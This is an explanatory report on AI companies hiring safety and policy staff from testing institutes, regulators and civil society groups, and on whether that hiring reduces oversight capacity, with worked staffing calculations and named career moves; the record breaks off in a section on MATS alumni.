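# AI companies' recruitment of safety and policy staff from regulators and civil society, and its effect on oversight capacity

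## What is oversight capacity, and how could company hiring reduce it?

Artificial intelligence (AI) companies recruit some of their safety and policy staff from the organisations that examine them: government testing institutes, regulators, legislatures, advocacy groups and research institutes. Most of the attention falls on frontier AI companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which develop the most capable general-purpose models. People also move from companies into public service. This movement between public bodies and the industry they oversee is usually called the revolving door, and it long predates AI.

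The concern specific to AI is that few people outside the companies that build frontier models understand them. *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs* (Frazier, 2026), co-written with Bharat Chandar, warns that academics and students are leaving universities for the AI companies, and that the public may end up without the knowledge it needs to govern those companies' products. Finding out whether this loss has happened requires defining what could be lost and calculating whether it has shrunk.

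### The institutions and their work

Testing institutes do the most technical part of public oversight. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, is a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It tests frontier models and publishes research, but it has no regulatory power and cannot order a company to change or withdraw a model. Its American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in the Commerce Department, originally the US AI Safety Institute. CAISI was recently given a third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting to the White House* (2026).

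Unlike testing institutes, regulators can compel companies to act. The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, enforces the rules for general-purpose models in the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. Legislatures write such laws and question the agencies that carry them out. For example, in August 2026 Congress started asking why CAISI had stopped publishing its reports on how safely certain models performed. Civil society covers groups outside government and the companies, including advocacy groups, think tanks, research institutes and the independent evaluators that test a developer's models or audit its safety practices.

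*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) argues that private auditors should do most audits of frontier companies, while governments set baseline standards and oversee the results, partly because most governments struggle to build and keep the necessary expertise at scale. Much oversight capacity would then be outside government, and oversight would suffer as much if a private evaluator lost its best testers as if a government agency did. Governments would still need their own experts to notice when an audit had become a formality.

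Testing is an obvious example of oversight work that needs experts. Sayash Kapoor, who studies how to evaluate AI agents (models that use software tools to carry out multi-step tasks), gave the Associated Press the example of an agent that books a flight. Older tests checked only whether the correct booking existed at the end. An agent can pass that check despite making a huge mistake along the way, so someone has to design a test that covers every step and then review the record of what the agent did.

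Companies' accounts of their own models can be hard to evaluate. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), a legal analysis of the AI Act, discusses the Act's requirement that developers give firms building on their models a "good understanding" of what the models can and cannot do. The Act is vague about what developers must tell these firms. A developer may report that its model does well on a broad range of tasks, with a few general caveats, and it takes a specialist to see which test is missing.

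The same analysis shows why drafting technical rules needs specialists. Article 15 of the Act lists attacks that high-risk systems must withstand, such as poisoned training data and inputs that trick a model into error. The list suits tampering at one identifiable point, but it fits agents poorly because someone can exploit an agent to do harm through a series of actions that are each innocent on their own.

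Investigations also require expertise, and a lack of it can go unnoticed for years. Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, interviewed grantmakers at a technology foundation who brought up racially targeted housing advertisements on Facebook. In their account, companies broke existing rules, sometimes for ten years, because enforcers did not understand what was happening and lacked the capacity to apply old rules to the technology industry. They described a shortage of experts without mentioning companies hiring any away, and any argument about recruitment has to allow for such shortages.

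Machine-learning researchers are only part of the oversight workforce. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) includes officials, lawyers, auditors and specialists in the affected fields among the people a state needs to govern AI systems already in use.

### Capacity, capture and inside knowledge

Oversight capacity is an institution's ability to examine AI companies and act on what it finds, given its staff, money, legal powers and access to models. A shortage of any one of these can limit the institution. If a company denies a testing institute access to its unreleased model, hiring two more testers will not help, and losing two will do little immediate harm. A regulator with ample legal powers but nobody able to read a technical file is instead limited by its staff. Prabhakar and colleagues add conditions that tend to be overlooked in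 recruitment drives, including suitable technical infrastructure, funding that continues after a strategy is announced, and a workable way for regulators with overlapping mandates to coordinate.

Loss of expertise is a fall in what an institution can do because skilled people leave or because it cannot hire them. It is easy to confuse with regulatory capture, which Wei and colleagues define by two conditions. A policy outcome must go against the public interest, and industry must have brought it about by influencing policymakers. Bad policy that no company influenced is not capture, and neither is successful lobbying for something that benefits the public. From earlier research they compile 15 mechanisms of influence, in five groups:

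| Group | Mechanisms | How industry uses them |
|---|---|---|
| Personal engagement | Advocacy; procedural obstruction | Lobbying officials, or stalling a process with lawsuits and repeated requests |
| Incentive shaping | Donations, gifts and bribes; private threats; revolving door | Giving officials something to hope for or to fear |
| Information capture | Agenda-setting; information management; information overload | Choosing the questions, withholding facts, or burying officials in submissions |
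| Cultural capture | Group identity; relationship networks; status | Benefiting from officials' deference to friends, peers and admired experts |
| Indirect capture | Academic capture; private regulator capture; public relations; media capture | Working through researchers, auditors, the press or public opinion |

This typology treats the revolving door as an incentive and does not consider the skills an agency loses when someone leaves. Wei and colleagues also held 17 interviews with AI policy experts in January and February 2024, and did not approach anyone then affiliated with a developer of general-purpose models. Agenda-setting came up in 15 of the interviews, advocacy in 13, academic capture in 10 and information management in 9. The experts disagreed about the revolving door. It was already pervasive in Congress, but some did not yet see it as a major issue for AI policy, and others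 expected it to become one once binding rules existed. Most did not think that US policy on general-purpose AI was captured. The sample is small and mostly American, and the interviews predate the application of the EU's rules for general-purpose models, so they are more useful for identifying possible channels of influence than for measuring them.

Capture and loss of expertise can make each other worse. In *Bridging the Expertise Gap*, a policy brief for the Canadian AI institute Mila, von Knebel points out that understaffed regulators depend more on the companies they oversee for information and support. Dickinson (2026), who opposes most AI-specific legislation, likewise argues in *Law Proofing the Future* that agencies without the expertise to regulate a new technology turn to the industry's own experts for guidance. He also doubts that legislatures and agencies could ever gather the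 detailed, fast-changing knowledge that good rules for AI would require. If he is right, keeping more experts in government would reduce the knowledge gap but not eliminate it.

Oversight capacity can also grow while independence from industry declines. Companies sometimes fund posts for technically trained staff in government, and one expert interviewed by Wei and colleagues said that extra technical expertise in congressional offices makes "the most extreme" forms of regulation somewhat less likely. Some would call that industry influence and others better-informed lawmaking, but the offices gain expertise in either case.

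A company can also gain inside knowledge from a hire. Suppose an official who writes testing rules joins a developer. If her agency cannot replace her, it has lost expertise. If she softened the rules in her last months because she wanted the job, and the public is worse off as a result, that is capture. If she can tell her new colleagues how the agency picks its cases and which tests it finds hard to run, the company has gained inside knowledge, which gives it an advantage even if an equally good successor replaces her immediately. A single move may involve all three effects or none.

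### How a hire turns into a loss

Company hiring can reduce oversight capacity directly by taking an expert away from a regulator or civil society group. The institution loses her skills and her knowledge of unfinished work, which a successor has to rebuild from files.

Less visibly, a candidate who might have joined the institution takes a company job instead. She never appears in any list of leavers, and the agency is left with a vacancy or a weaker appointment. Frazier's essay suggests that hiring may also make the remaining pool of recruits worse as well as smaller, because company researchers work with models months ahead of anything the public can use, and the knowledge of people outside may go out of date.

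Losing a leader can do more damage than losing one person's work, because the team may stop setting priorities or approving publications. CAISI has lost two directors, but company recruitment is a poor explanation. The government fired a new director within days of his appointment in April 2026. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of the parent institute has since doubled as acting director. The Associated Press does not link the resignation to a company job.

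Finally, people who stay may work differently because they hope for a company job later. The studies that von Knebel summarises disagree about whether this makes them more lenient. Some find that industry prefers to hire regulators of above-average toughness, which would reward officials for acquiring real expertise. Other evidence suggests that commissioners grow friendlier to industry in their final year before taking a job there. If people do become more lenient, the harm is closer to capture than to a loss of expertise, because their organisation still has their skills.

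### Counting the loss

The staff of any institution follow a simple equation:

next year's staff = this year's staff − leavers + joiners

Net flow is the number of people who join minus the number who leave. A list of people who left for AI companies covers only some of the leavers and none of the joiners. Some joiners come from the same companies. According to Mint's *AI oversight*, an opinion column from September 2026, UK AISI's technical staff include people from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, many of whom took a pay cut.

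A hypothetical institute has 90 specialists, and 18 of them leave in a year. The institute replaces them all, so its headcount returns to 90. But each post stays empty for six months, so the institute loses 18 × 0.5 = 9 person-years of work (a person-year is what one specialist does in a year). Each replacement then works at half the normal output for the first six months while learning the job, so the institute loses another 18 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 4.5 person-years. The total loss is 13.5 person-years out of 90, or 15% of the year's capacity.

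AI companies' hiring accounts for only part of this loss. If 6 of the 18 people who left went to work for an AI company, their departures account for 6 × 0.75 = 4.5 person-years, or 5% of capacity. Even this is too high if some of the six would have left anyway. Suppose two of them would otherwise have gone to a university or a bank. Then the companies' hiring accounts for four departures, which is 3 person-years, or 3.3% of capacity. This is still a loss, but it is much smaller than the 15% that a newspaper could truthfully report for turnover as a whole.

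Lost recruits can reduce capacity more than extra departures do. Suppose a fifth of the institute's staff still leave every year, but competition from companies cuts its recruitment from 18 people a year to 12. Staff fall from 90 to 84 after one year and to about 79 after two. If nothing changes, they settle at 60, because a fifth of 60 is 12 and departures then match recruitment. The institute loses a third of its staff without any increase in the number leaving for AI companies.

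The calculation so far treats specialists as interchangeable, which they are not. Suppose that 18 of the 90 each do three times as much work as each of the others. Total capacity is then 72 × 1 + 18 × 3 = 126 units. Companies presumably want the strongest people, so assume that all 6 who leave come from this group and that the institute replaces them with ordinary specialists. Headcount stays at 90, but the institute loses 6 × 2 = 12 units, or 9.5% of its capacity. This loss recurs every year until other specialists reach the output of those who left. The loss is larger in the first year if we include the empty posts and slow start from the earlier example. Each of the six posts then yields 0.25 units instead of 3, for a total loss of 16.5 units, or 13%.

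The same six departures can therefore reduce a year's capacity by 5% or 13%, depending on who leaves, even though the staff count would be the same. These numbers are invented, and real output is harder to add up. If only one person knows how to run a particular biological-weapons test, for example, that person may be worth more than any multiple would suggest. The replacements could also be better than the people who left.

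### What proof would need

To show that company hiring has reduced an institution's capacity, an investigator would need to know where all its departing staff went, including those whose moves weren't reported. The significance of a dozen recorded moves to AI companies depends on whether 15 people left or 150.

The time it takes to refill posts matters nearly as much. In the first example above, filling each vacancy in two months instead of six would cut the year's loss from 15% to 8.3%, even if the same people left. The effects of slow government hiring and company recruitment therefore multiply, and a study that measured only departures would lead readers to attribute both effects to the companies.

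Lost capacity should also show in the institution's work, as late evaluations, dropped investigations or delays in drafting rules. These signs are still not enough to identify the cause. CAISI's silence is a very clear drop in visible output, and the departures that the Associated Press mentions might have contributed to it. So might the lack of a permanent director, or a budget of $10 million a year. According to two former officials, the centre's officials have also recently begun reporting informally to a White House office, which critics fear could lead to altered or muted findings. Outsiders can't tell how much of the silence each of these factors explains.

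The hardest thing to establish is what would have happened if the company had not made the hire. The expert might have stayed, or she might have left for a university. A candidate who never joined the institution might not have received an offer from it, or might have turned one down. Interviews with people who left help a little. A better study would follow comparable teams for several years to see whether output diverged between those that lost people to AI companies and those that did not. However, teams in this field are so small that one unusual person could swing the result.

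### Why LinkedIn histories are weak data

Agencies rarely publish where their former staff go, so researchers may use LinkedIn to reconstruct careers. But people write their own LinkedIn entries and can change them at any time. In the working paper *Time Travel on Professional Profiles*, which has not been peer reviewed, Bloom, Moore and colleagues (2026) measured how often people make such changes. They used records of profile changes from the data company Revelio Labs to reconstruct US profiles for each month from August 2020 to January 2026. They limited the sample to people with at least 100 connections, about 29.4 million profiles, and counted an edit as retroactive only if it changed the title or description of a job the person had left at least 60 days earlier.

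About one user in five had made such an edit (Bloom and colleagues' paper gives both 19.2% and 19.7%, and its online abstract uses the higher figure). The median edit came more than four years after the job ended. AI vocabulary in the additions grew more than fivefold after ChatGPT's release in late 2022. Anyone using 2026 profiles to measure how common AI skills were in 2022 would therefore overestimate them by around 30%.

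Retroactive editing of job histories may especially distort data on people who leave oversight bodies for AI companies. Such editing is most common in technology and information, at 31.6% of workers according to The Next Web's *Workers are rewriting their LinkedIn histories*, and it reaches 70.6% among AI product managers. Workers who switched employers were about twice as likely to edit an old job around the time of the move as they had been a year earlier. A former official who joins an AI company is therefore a plausible candidate, and may have changed her old post from data analyst to a job in AI policy.

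The error can make a rise look like a fall. For example, an agency might have had 100 people with AI in their job descriptions in 2022 and 110 in 2026, a rise of 10%. If later profile edits inflated the 2022 count by 30%, a researcher using today's profiles would count 130 people for that year and report a 15% fall.

An edit doesn't prove exaggeration, since people may be adding true details they had left out or describing old work in current terms. Bloom and colleagues studied titles and descriptions, not employers or dates, so their results do not show that people invent or misdate their moves. A profile can still be a reasonable lead on where a particular official went next, to check against a company announcement or a personnel record. Profiles are much less reliable for counting how many AI experts an agency used to have, and they don't show how long an official's post stayed vacant.

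## Who has left government for AI companies, and for what jobs?

Few people have tried to count how many officials have left government for AI companies. One attempt is the Revolving Door Project's *Tracking the Revolving Door Between AI and Former Biden Officials* (2026), which lists more than 100 senior Biden administration staff who went on to jobs or board seats in the AI industry. The Revolving Door Project is a US watchdog group that campaigns against corporate influence in the executive branch.

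### How the Revolving Door Project counts

The group searched for former executive-branch employees at AI companies and checked their careers against professional biographies and government records. It judged seniority by job title and scope of work, and it included political appointees, who normally leave when their president does.

The list defines the AI industry broadly. It includes firms whose business depends heavily on AI, but not those that merely use AI products. It therefore counts equally the former officials who join model developers such as OpenAI, cloud companies, chip makers, defence contractors, lobby groups, consultancies with AI clients, and venture capital firms that invest in AI startups.

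The Revolving Door Project's *What the AI Industry Gains from Hiring Former Biden Officials* (2026) lists former officials, of whom OpenAI hired 22, Anthropic 14, Meta 9 and the data-analysis contractor Palantir 3. Together these companies hired 48, and more than half of the people on the list went elsewhere. OpenAI's recruits came from the Commerce, Defense, Justice and Treasury departments and the White House. Anthropic's came from Commerce, Defense, Homeland Security, State and the White House, and all of Meta's came from State or the White House. Some people worked in several departments, so adding departmental totals would count them more than once.

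The list leaves out junior staff, congressional aides, state officials and anyone who served only under another president. It also leaves out everyone who stayed in government or took a job outside AI, so it cannot show the departure rate or whether officials chose AI companies more often than banks, law firms or universities.

Even a departure rate would be hard to interpret, because political appointees had to leave in January 2025 regardless of any offer from an AI company. The Revolving Door Project also accepts that the Trump administration's cuts may have pushed out other senior officials who had planned to stay. It argues that their choice of an AI company is still revealing because they had plenty of other job options. The choice may reveal their motives, but an agency loses the same skills whether a former official joins an AI company or a hospital.

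### Elizabeth Kelly and the counterfactual

Elizabeth Kelly's move to Anthropic matters most for oversight capacity because she ran a testing institute. As the first director of the US AI Safety Institute, now CAISI, she reached agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that let the institute test their models before release. Insurance Journal reported that she left in February 2025 after a year in the post. She is now Anthropic's Head of Beneficial Deployments, according to Concordia's short biography, *Elizabeth Kelly*. The biography does not date the move, but The Daily Beast described her as an Anthropic employee in 2025, so she joined within a year of leaving the institute.

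Anthropic's hiring of Kelly may not have caused the institute to lose its director, because she might have left that spring anyway. She left within weeks of Donald Trump's inauguration, when he had already revoked Biden's 2023 executive order on AI and his plans for the institute were unclear. Kelly had worked on AI policy in Biden's White House and had advised his transition team, so the new administration might well have replaced her.

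It would be easier to tell whether Kelly would have left anyway if we knew whether she was already discussing a job with Anthropic when she resigned, and whether the new administration had asked her to stay. If there was a 90% chance that she would have left at about the same time without any offer from an AI company, Anthropic's hiring would account for a tenth of one departure. At 50% it would account for half, though a list of moves would show one departure in both cases.

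Anthropic's hiring of Kelly could also have reduced oversight capacity elsewhere. She might otherwise have joined an independent evaluator or a state regulator, and her experience negotiating access to unreleased models would have been valuable to either.

Kelly was a leader rather than a tester. She trained as a lawyer, worked on economic policy and held a senior post at a financial technology startup. When she left, the institute may have lost contacts, negotiating skill and some sense of direction, but probably not the ability to run any particular test.

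### From Downing Street and the Treasury

British moves are easier to date because the Advisory Committee on Business Appointments (ACOBA) published its advice to former ministers and senior officials about new jobs once they had taken up those jobs.

Liam Booth-Smith, Rishi Sunak's chief of staff in Downing Street, left in May 2024 and started at Anthropic in May 2025, according to ACOBA's *Liam Booth-Smith* (2025). He had applied for an advertised full-time post in External Affairs. According to ACOBA's *Advice Letter* (2025) on the appointment, he would help to develop the company's policy positions, reach out to interested organisations across Europe and work on the wider implications of AI. In government he had met Anthropic once, as a silent observer when Sunak received the heads of three AI companies in May 2023.

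Sunak left office in July 2024 and became a senior adviser to Anthropic about 15 months later, in October 2025. ACOBA's *Advice Letter* (2025) on that role describes it as a paid, part-time position advising the company's leaders on economic and geopolitical trends. He said he would donate his pay to a charity that he and his wife had founded. A second ACOBA *Advice Letter* (2025) covers a similar role at Microsoft, announced the same month. As prime minister, Sunak had been the driving force behind the 2023 AI Safety Summit and had announced the institute that became UK AISI. The Cabinet Office knew of no decision he had made that was specific to Anthropic.

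ACOBA barred both men from lobbying the UK government for the company until two years after each left office. Sunak's ban therefore ended in July 2026, nine months after he started the job. Both men's duty not to use privileged information has no end date.

George Osborne left government in 2016 after six years as chancellor of the exchequer, the UK's finance minister. According to Reuters' *OpenAI taps former UK finance minister Osborne to lead global Stargate expansion* (2025), he was to start in January 2026 as a managing director of OpenAI and head of OpenAI for Countries, which extends the company's data-centre programme abroad. RTÉ reported that he and OpenAI's global affairs chief, Chris Lehane, have since been pitching the project to government officials.

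| Person | Public post | Left | Company job | Started | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elizabeth Kelly | Director, US AI Safety Institute | February 2025 | Head of Beneficial Deployments, Anthropic | By the end of 2025 | Under a year |
| Liam Booth-Smith | Chief of staff, Downing Street | May 2024 | External Affairs, Anthropic | May 2025 | About 12 months |
| Rishi Sunak | Prime minister | July 2024 | Senior adviser, Anthropic and Microsoft | October 2025 | About 15 months |
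| George Osborne | Chancellor of the exchequer | 2016 | Head of OpenAI for Countries | January 2026 | More than 9 years |

None of the three British moves took a serving official out of an oversight body. Booth-Smith had left Downing Street about a year before he took his company job, and Sunak about 15 months before he took his, while Osborne had left office six years before ChatGPT came out. However, Sunak was still an MP when he joined Anthropic, and Booth-Smith was a member of the House of Lords. Parliament, also an oversight body, kept both men's knowledge, but both now had a financial interest in a company that it may need to regulate. Parliamentary rules ban them from paid lobbying.

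### What kinds of job they took

Osborne has a government-affairs role, meaning a company job that involves dealing with governments, although he seems to spend more time selling than arguing about rules. Booth-Smith's job is close to a government-affairs role, but for two years he could not deal with the UK government on Anthropic's behalf. Sunak gives strategic advice, and Kelly works on uses of AI that benefit the public. None of the four does technical safety work, such as testing models for dangerous capabilities.

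The Revolving Door Project names 13 other recruits from the Biden administration and describes the new jobs of eight. Five of the eight deal with governments or public policy:

- Katrina Mulligan, a former defence official, heads OpenAI's national security partnerships with the US government.
- Sasha Baker, who worked at the Defense Department and the National Security Council, works on national security policy at OpenAI.
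- Joel Meyer, who set up the Department of Homeland Security's first AI task force, runs Anthropic's work with civilian federal agencies.
- Molly Montgomery and Alicia Romano, both formerly of the State Department, work on public policy at Meta.

Of the other three, one manages a child safety project at Meta and two have advisory or deployment jobs at Palantir. None of the eight clearly does technical safety work. But the group chose these examples to illustrate political influence, so they may not be typical of the others on its list.

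OpenAI has also hired Dean Ball, the main author of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, which he wrote as an adviser in the White House science office. He then joined the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, and moved to OpenAI in July 2026 to lead a new team called Strategic Futures, according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI Brings In Ex-Trump AI Advisor Dean Ball*. The team covers catastrophic risk and the relationship between governments and frontier AI companies, which is closer to safety than most policy jobs, though it isn't testing work. A count of only direct moves from government to companies would exclude him.

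Some recruits with government experience had already left government when AI companies hired them. Jessica Schumer, who was chief of staff at Barack Obama's Council of Economic Advisers, now runs OpenAI's state policy work in the northeastern US. Axios' *OpenAI expands policy team amid legislative headwinds* (2026) reports that she came from Amazon. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer, also worked in Obama's White House but had most recently led a think tank. Other former officials advise companies without joining the staff. Anthropic's national security advisory council, for example, includes a former deputy director of the CIA.

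A person's previous work matters more for oversight capacity than the job they take at an AI company, though the new job gives some indication of why the company wanted them. UK AISI loses a tester even if that person leaves to sell software, but it loses no testing skill if a press officer leaves to join a company's safety team. A useful count would therefore record what each person did before leaving and whether any remaining staff could do that work.

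By that standard, most of the named moves removed skill in making policy rather than in testing or enforcement, though policy skill still matters. For example, OpenAI hired Morgan Dwyer and Benjamin Schwartz from the Commerce Department's CHIPS Program Office, which subsidised semiconductor manufacturing. Dwyer had directed the construction of a $39 billion investment portfolio, and Schwartz had led the office's national security division. People who know the chip industry that well would be useful to any agency that wanted to control exports of AI chips or monitor large data centres.

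### Why testers are missing from the record

AI companies would be most likely to damage technical oversight by hiring model testers from UK AISI or CAISI, specialists from the EU AI Office, or investigators from competition and data-protection authorities. No documented move of this kind is as clear as those above, and none of these bodies appears to publish where its former staff go.

Moves by junior technical staff are not necessarily rare, but they are easily missed. ACOBA's published advice covered ministers and the most senior officials, the Revolving Door Project lists senior staff, and journalists write about well-known people. A 29-year-old who ran cyber tests for two years and then joined a company's safety team would not appear in any of these sources, yet she could be harder to replace than a former minister.

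Institutions could publish the missing figures without naming anyone, although those with small teams might have to combine several years of data so that readers could not identify individuals.

### What lobbying registers miss

Lobbying registers are another place to look for former officials. Bloomberg Government calculated from disclosures that Washington lobbyists earned almost $130 million from AI-related work in one year. But in the US, employees who do not regularly contact officials need not register, even if their whole job is political.

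Hall and Sun (2026), in *Investing in Political Expertise*, estimated how many such employees there are across all industries. They used LinkedIn profiles of roughly 100 million workers from Revelio Labs, which also supplied Bloom and colleagues' data. They searched for job titles containing words such as "policy" or "government" and found 1.56 million possible policy positions, but many were false matches. A government contract manager, for example, usually works in sales.

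To correct for this, Hall and Sun used the language model GPT-4 to identify which of more than 40,000 job advertisements described real policy work. It classified 91% of those with "public policy" in the title as policy work, but only 43% of the larger group with "policy" in the title. When Hall and Sun checked 500 advertisements by hand, their judgments matched GPT-4's classifications on 95.8% of them. They used the classifications to estimate the probability that each LinkedIn position was a policy job, allowing for the firm's industry and size and for the year. The total is the sum of these probabilities, so 100 people who each have a 43% chance of being policy workers count as 43.

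The companies had an estimated 259,000 policy workers in the US and 13,000 registered lobbyists, a ratio of 20 to 1, so lobbying registers miss about 95% of this political workforce. The ratio falls to 13 to 1 if staff who work mainly on regulatory compliance are excluded.

Lobbying registers are a poor guide to how many people a company employs to influence policy, but they capture more of those who used to work in government. Nearly 70% of the lobbyists had worked in government, compared with 1.8% of the policy workers. Applying these percentages to the totals gives about 9,000 former officials among the lobbyists and 4,600 among the policy workers. On that rough calculation, which assumes that nobody belongs to both groups, registers miss about a third of the former officials.

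Frontier AI companies could differ considerably from the companies in Hall and Sun's data, where drug companies have four of the five largest policy teams and 42% of the policy advertisements analysed were for compliance jobs such as preparing regulatory submissions. Meta averaged about 126 policy workers and 64 lobbyists, a ratio of only 2 to 1. If AI companies recruit more of their policy staff from government than drug companies do, a larger share of the former officials they employ would be missing from lobbying registers. ACOBA's conditions steered Booth-Smith and Sunak, for example, towards internal policy and strategy work, which would not require registration in the US.

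Hall and Sun could not see what policy workers do each day or how much time they spend on politics. They describe these employees as not regularly speaking to US officials, yet about 16% of the job advertisements were for advocacy with policymakers, so some of these employees may be doing work much like lobbying.

### What the companies gain

Critics say companies hire former officials for their inside knowledge and privileged access. The Revolving Door Project argues that AI companies are preparing for a future Democratic administration in which their recruits' former colleagues, or the recruits themselves, will hold power. It points out that OpenAI wants federal law to override state AI laws, and that OpenAI and Anthropic want faster permits for data centres. Former officials know who makes such decisions and which arguments have worked before. The British MP Alex Sobel told The Guardian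 he feared technology companies were hiring former senior politicians to weaken regulation.

City AM's *Why Westminster’s finest keep ending up on Big Tech’s payroll* suggests that Booth-Smith is valuable to Anthropic less for his access than for his knowledge of how the British government makes AI policy and what worries its civil servants. This is an outside commentator's interpretation, but it explains why a company might want someone who isn't allowed to lobby.

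The companies and their recruits describe the jobs differently. Sunak told ACOBA that his background in finance and technology and his grasp of geopolitics, not his time in office, suited him to the role. Booth-Smith said he would work on future policy questions without relying on privileged information. OpenAI's Brad Lightcap said governments need help to see how AI fits into their economies and public services, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hires Ex-UK Treasury Chief Osborne for Global AI Push* (2025). Ball was more direct about influence, saying his team would help OpenAI's leaders shape frontier AI policy.

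These statements deserve some caution because Sunak and Booth-Smith were writing to a committee whose task was to find conflicts of interest, which gave them good reason to play down their contacts. It is also hard to believe that Anthropic valued Sunak's knowledge of world affairs but saw no value in his having been prime minister. A company can want both a former official's judgement and their contacts, and the official may not know which mattered more.

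Access also depends on who is in power. According to Varnham O'Regan's *As Tech Leaders Flatter Trump, Anthropic Takes a Cooler Approach*, Anthropic annoyed Trump officials who worked on AI by hiring several Biden staff, and was later close to choosing a Republican for its top government-relations job. The irritation lasted, and MRC Free Speech America (2026), a conservative site, reported that David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, had publicly attacked Anthropic for these hires. At least with the Trump administration, they seem to have done the company more harm than good.

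A former official's inside knowledge becomes less useful over time. ACOBA judged that 14 months and a change of government had made Sunak's information less useful, though it could not be sure that all of it was obsolete. The concern is greater for Kelly, whose gap between jobs was shorter and whose knowledge was more specific. She had negotiated the terms on which the institute could test Anthropic's models, so she may have known how far the institute would compromise. That information would help Anthropic in any renegotiation, even if she never contacted a former colleague.

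## Have advocacy groups, research institutes and independent evaluators lost experts?

Much of the scrutiny of AI companies comes from people who work for neither a government nor a developer. Independent evaluators carry out tests and audits, and advocacy groups bring lawsuits, which can force a company to hand over documents it would not have published. Think tanks and academics help legislators write laws on subjects that few legislative staff know well. People outside government can also criticise companies more freely than officials can. UK AISI, for example, cannot legally demand access to a model, so its staff have good reason not to antagonise the companies that grant it.

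Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, now Anthropic's chief global affairs officer, co-led a 2025 study that informed SB 53, a recent California law, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic appoints Mariano-Florentino Cuellar as first global affairs chief*. SB 53 protects whistleblowers at AI companies and requires high-revenue developers to report on their standards and on incidents, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. Anthropic endorsed the bill and hired Cuéllar a little over a year after the study came out.

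### Who gives regulators evidence

US federal agencies generally have to invite and consider public comments on a proposed rule before issuing it. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) used such comments to find out who supplies agencies with evidence about AI. They collected responses to 40 proposed rules and requests for information from 10 agencies, and kept the 2,664 comments that were at least two pages long and weren't mass-campaign letters.

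A language model then extracted the sources each comment cited. On comments the researchers had marked up by hand, it found between 81% and 90% of the citations, but about a fifth of what it extracted was wrong.

Businesses submitted the most comments of any group but cited the fewest sources of any kind of organisation. A business comment of typical length cited about 4 sources. According to the researchers' statistical model, a civil society comment of the same length would cite about 9, and a university comment nearly 10. Universities cited research articles about eight times as often as businesses did. Civil society groups cited more research, law, government documents and websites than businesses did.

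Industry also sends regulators evidence through trade associations, which often represent the same companies. They cited 1.67 times as many sources as businesses did, and the gap between trade associations and civil society was not statistically significant. Citation counts are also a crude measure of a comment's value. A developer could describe how its own model behaves without citing anything, and an agency might learn more from that than from a comment with 30 footnotes.

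If companies hired the researchers behind the civil society and university comments, agencies would lose some of their best-documented outside evidence. A few organisations produce much of it. More than half of the 779 commenters cited their own work at least once, but 38 of them accounted for 55% of those citations. Thirteen of the 38 were civil society organisations and nine were universities. Tran and colleagues worry that a few organisations could narrow the evidence regulators see by repeatedly citing themselves. This concentration also makes recruitment riskier, because a company could cut off much of the new evidence by hiring from only a few teams.

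It is less clear how much the evidence influences agencies. Tran and colleagues could not measure its effect because many of the proposals have not led to rules. They cite an analysis of 854 federal rules, which found that agencies left the binding text unchanged in about two-thirds of the instances where they referred to public comments.

### Three moves to Anthropic

Anthropic recruited Cuéllar from a social science research centre at Stanford University, rather than from the Carnegie Endowment, the foreign-policy think tank he had led for nearly five years. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) announced in January 2026 that he would leave in July to run the centre and a scholarship programme at Stanford. He had held those posts for about a month when he accepted Anthropic's offer, according to Social Science Space's *Cuéllar Leaving Newly Begun Post at CASBS for Global Policy Role* (2026). Carnegie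 would therefore have needed a new president even if Anthropic had not hired him.

The hire did remove someone who oversaw Anthropic. Since January, Cuéllar had been a trustee of the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent four-person body meant to hold it to its public-benefit mission. He stepped down to join the company, as Anthropic confirmed when it announced his appointment. For about six months he had therefore led a think tank that works on AI while serving on an AI company's trust, so any concern about his independence applies from January, when he became a trustee, rather than from August.

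Holden Karnofsky reached Anthropic less directly, by way of the Carnegie Endowment. He co-founded Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, one of the largest funders of work to reduce AI risk. Berger (2024) announced Karnofsky's departure in April 2024 in *Holden Karnofsky is Leaving Open Phil for the Carnegie Endowment*. In *Joining the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace*, Karnofsky (2024) explained that he no longer did much grantmaking. Carnegie's *Holden Karnofsky* page lists him as a former visiting scholar. Fortune (2025) reported that he had joined Anthropic by February 2025. Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, is his wife, and he once shared a home with its chief executive, Dario Amodei.

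Open Philanthropy therefore lost Karnofsky to a think tank, and the think tank lost him from a visiting scholar post, which is usually temporary. But his subject at Carnegie was very close to the work of a testing institute. He planned to study which AI capabilities could lead to a catastrophe, how to spot early signs of them and what protective measures they would require. He now works on much the same problem for one developer, Anthropic. According to the Berkman Klein Center's *Holden Karnofsky* page, he works there on the Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how the company will handle increasingly dangerous models.

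In *Leaving Open Philanthropy going to Anthropic* (2025), Joe Carlsmith wrote that he had just left Open Philanthropy, a funder, after almost seven years and would start at Anthropic in mid-November. At Open Philanthropy he had joined and later led a team that studied how soon advanced AI might arrive and how dangerous it might be. The team published long reports so that outsiders who didn't trust Open Philanthropy's staff could check its reasoning. Carlsmith now works on Claude's constitution, the document that describes how Anthropic wants its models to behave, according to Forethought's *Joe Carlsmith* page.

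The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, also lost Dean Ball to OpenAI, although he had worked at the think tank only since leaving the White House.

None of these four people tested models or brought lawsuits for a living, so their moves are weak evidence of whether independent evaluators and digital-rights groups have lost experts. As with the officials who left government, the record overrepresents well-known people and does not show what share of staff left.

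### Where the trainees go

Training programmes could supply better figures because they can ask their graduates where they work. One of the best known is MATS, an AI safety research fellowship that pairs about 120 fellows with about 100 mentors in each cohort. It surveyed its alumni in the third quarter of 2025 and received 123 replies. It did not publish a response rate, and it warns that successful and engaged alumni were more likely to reply.

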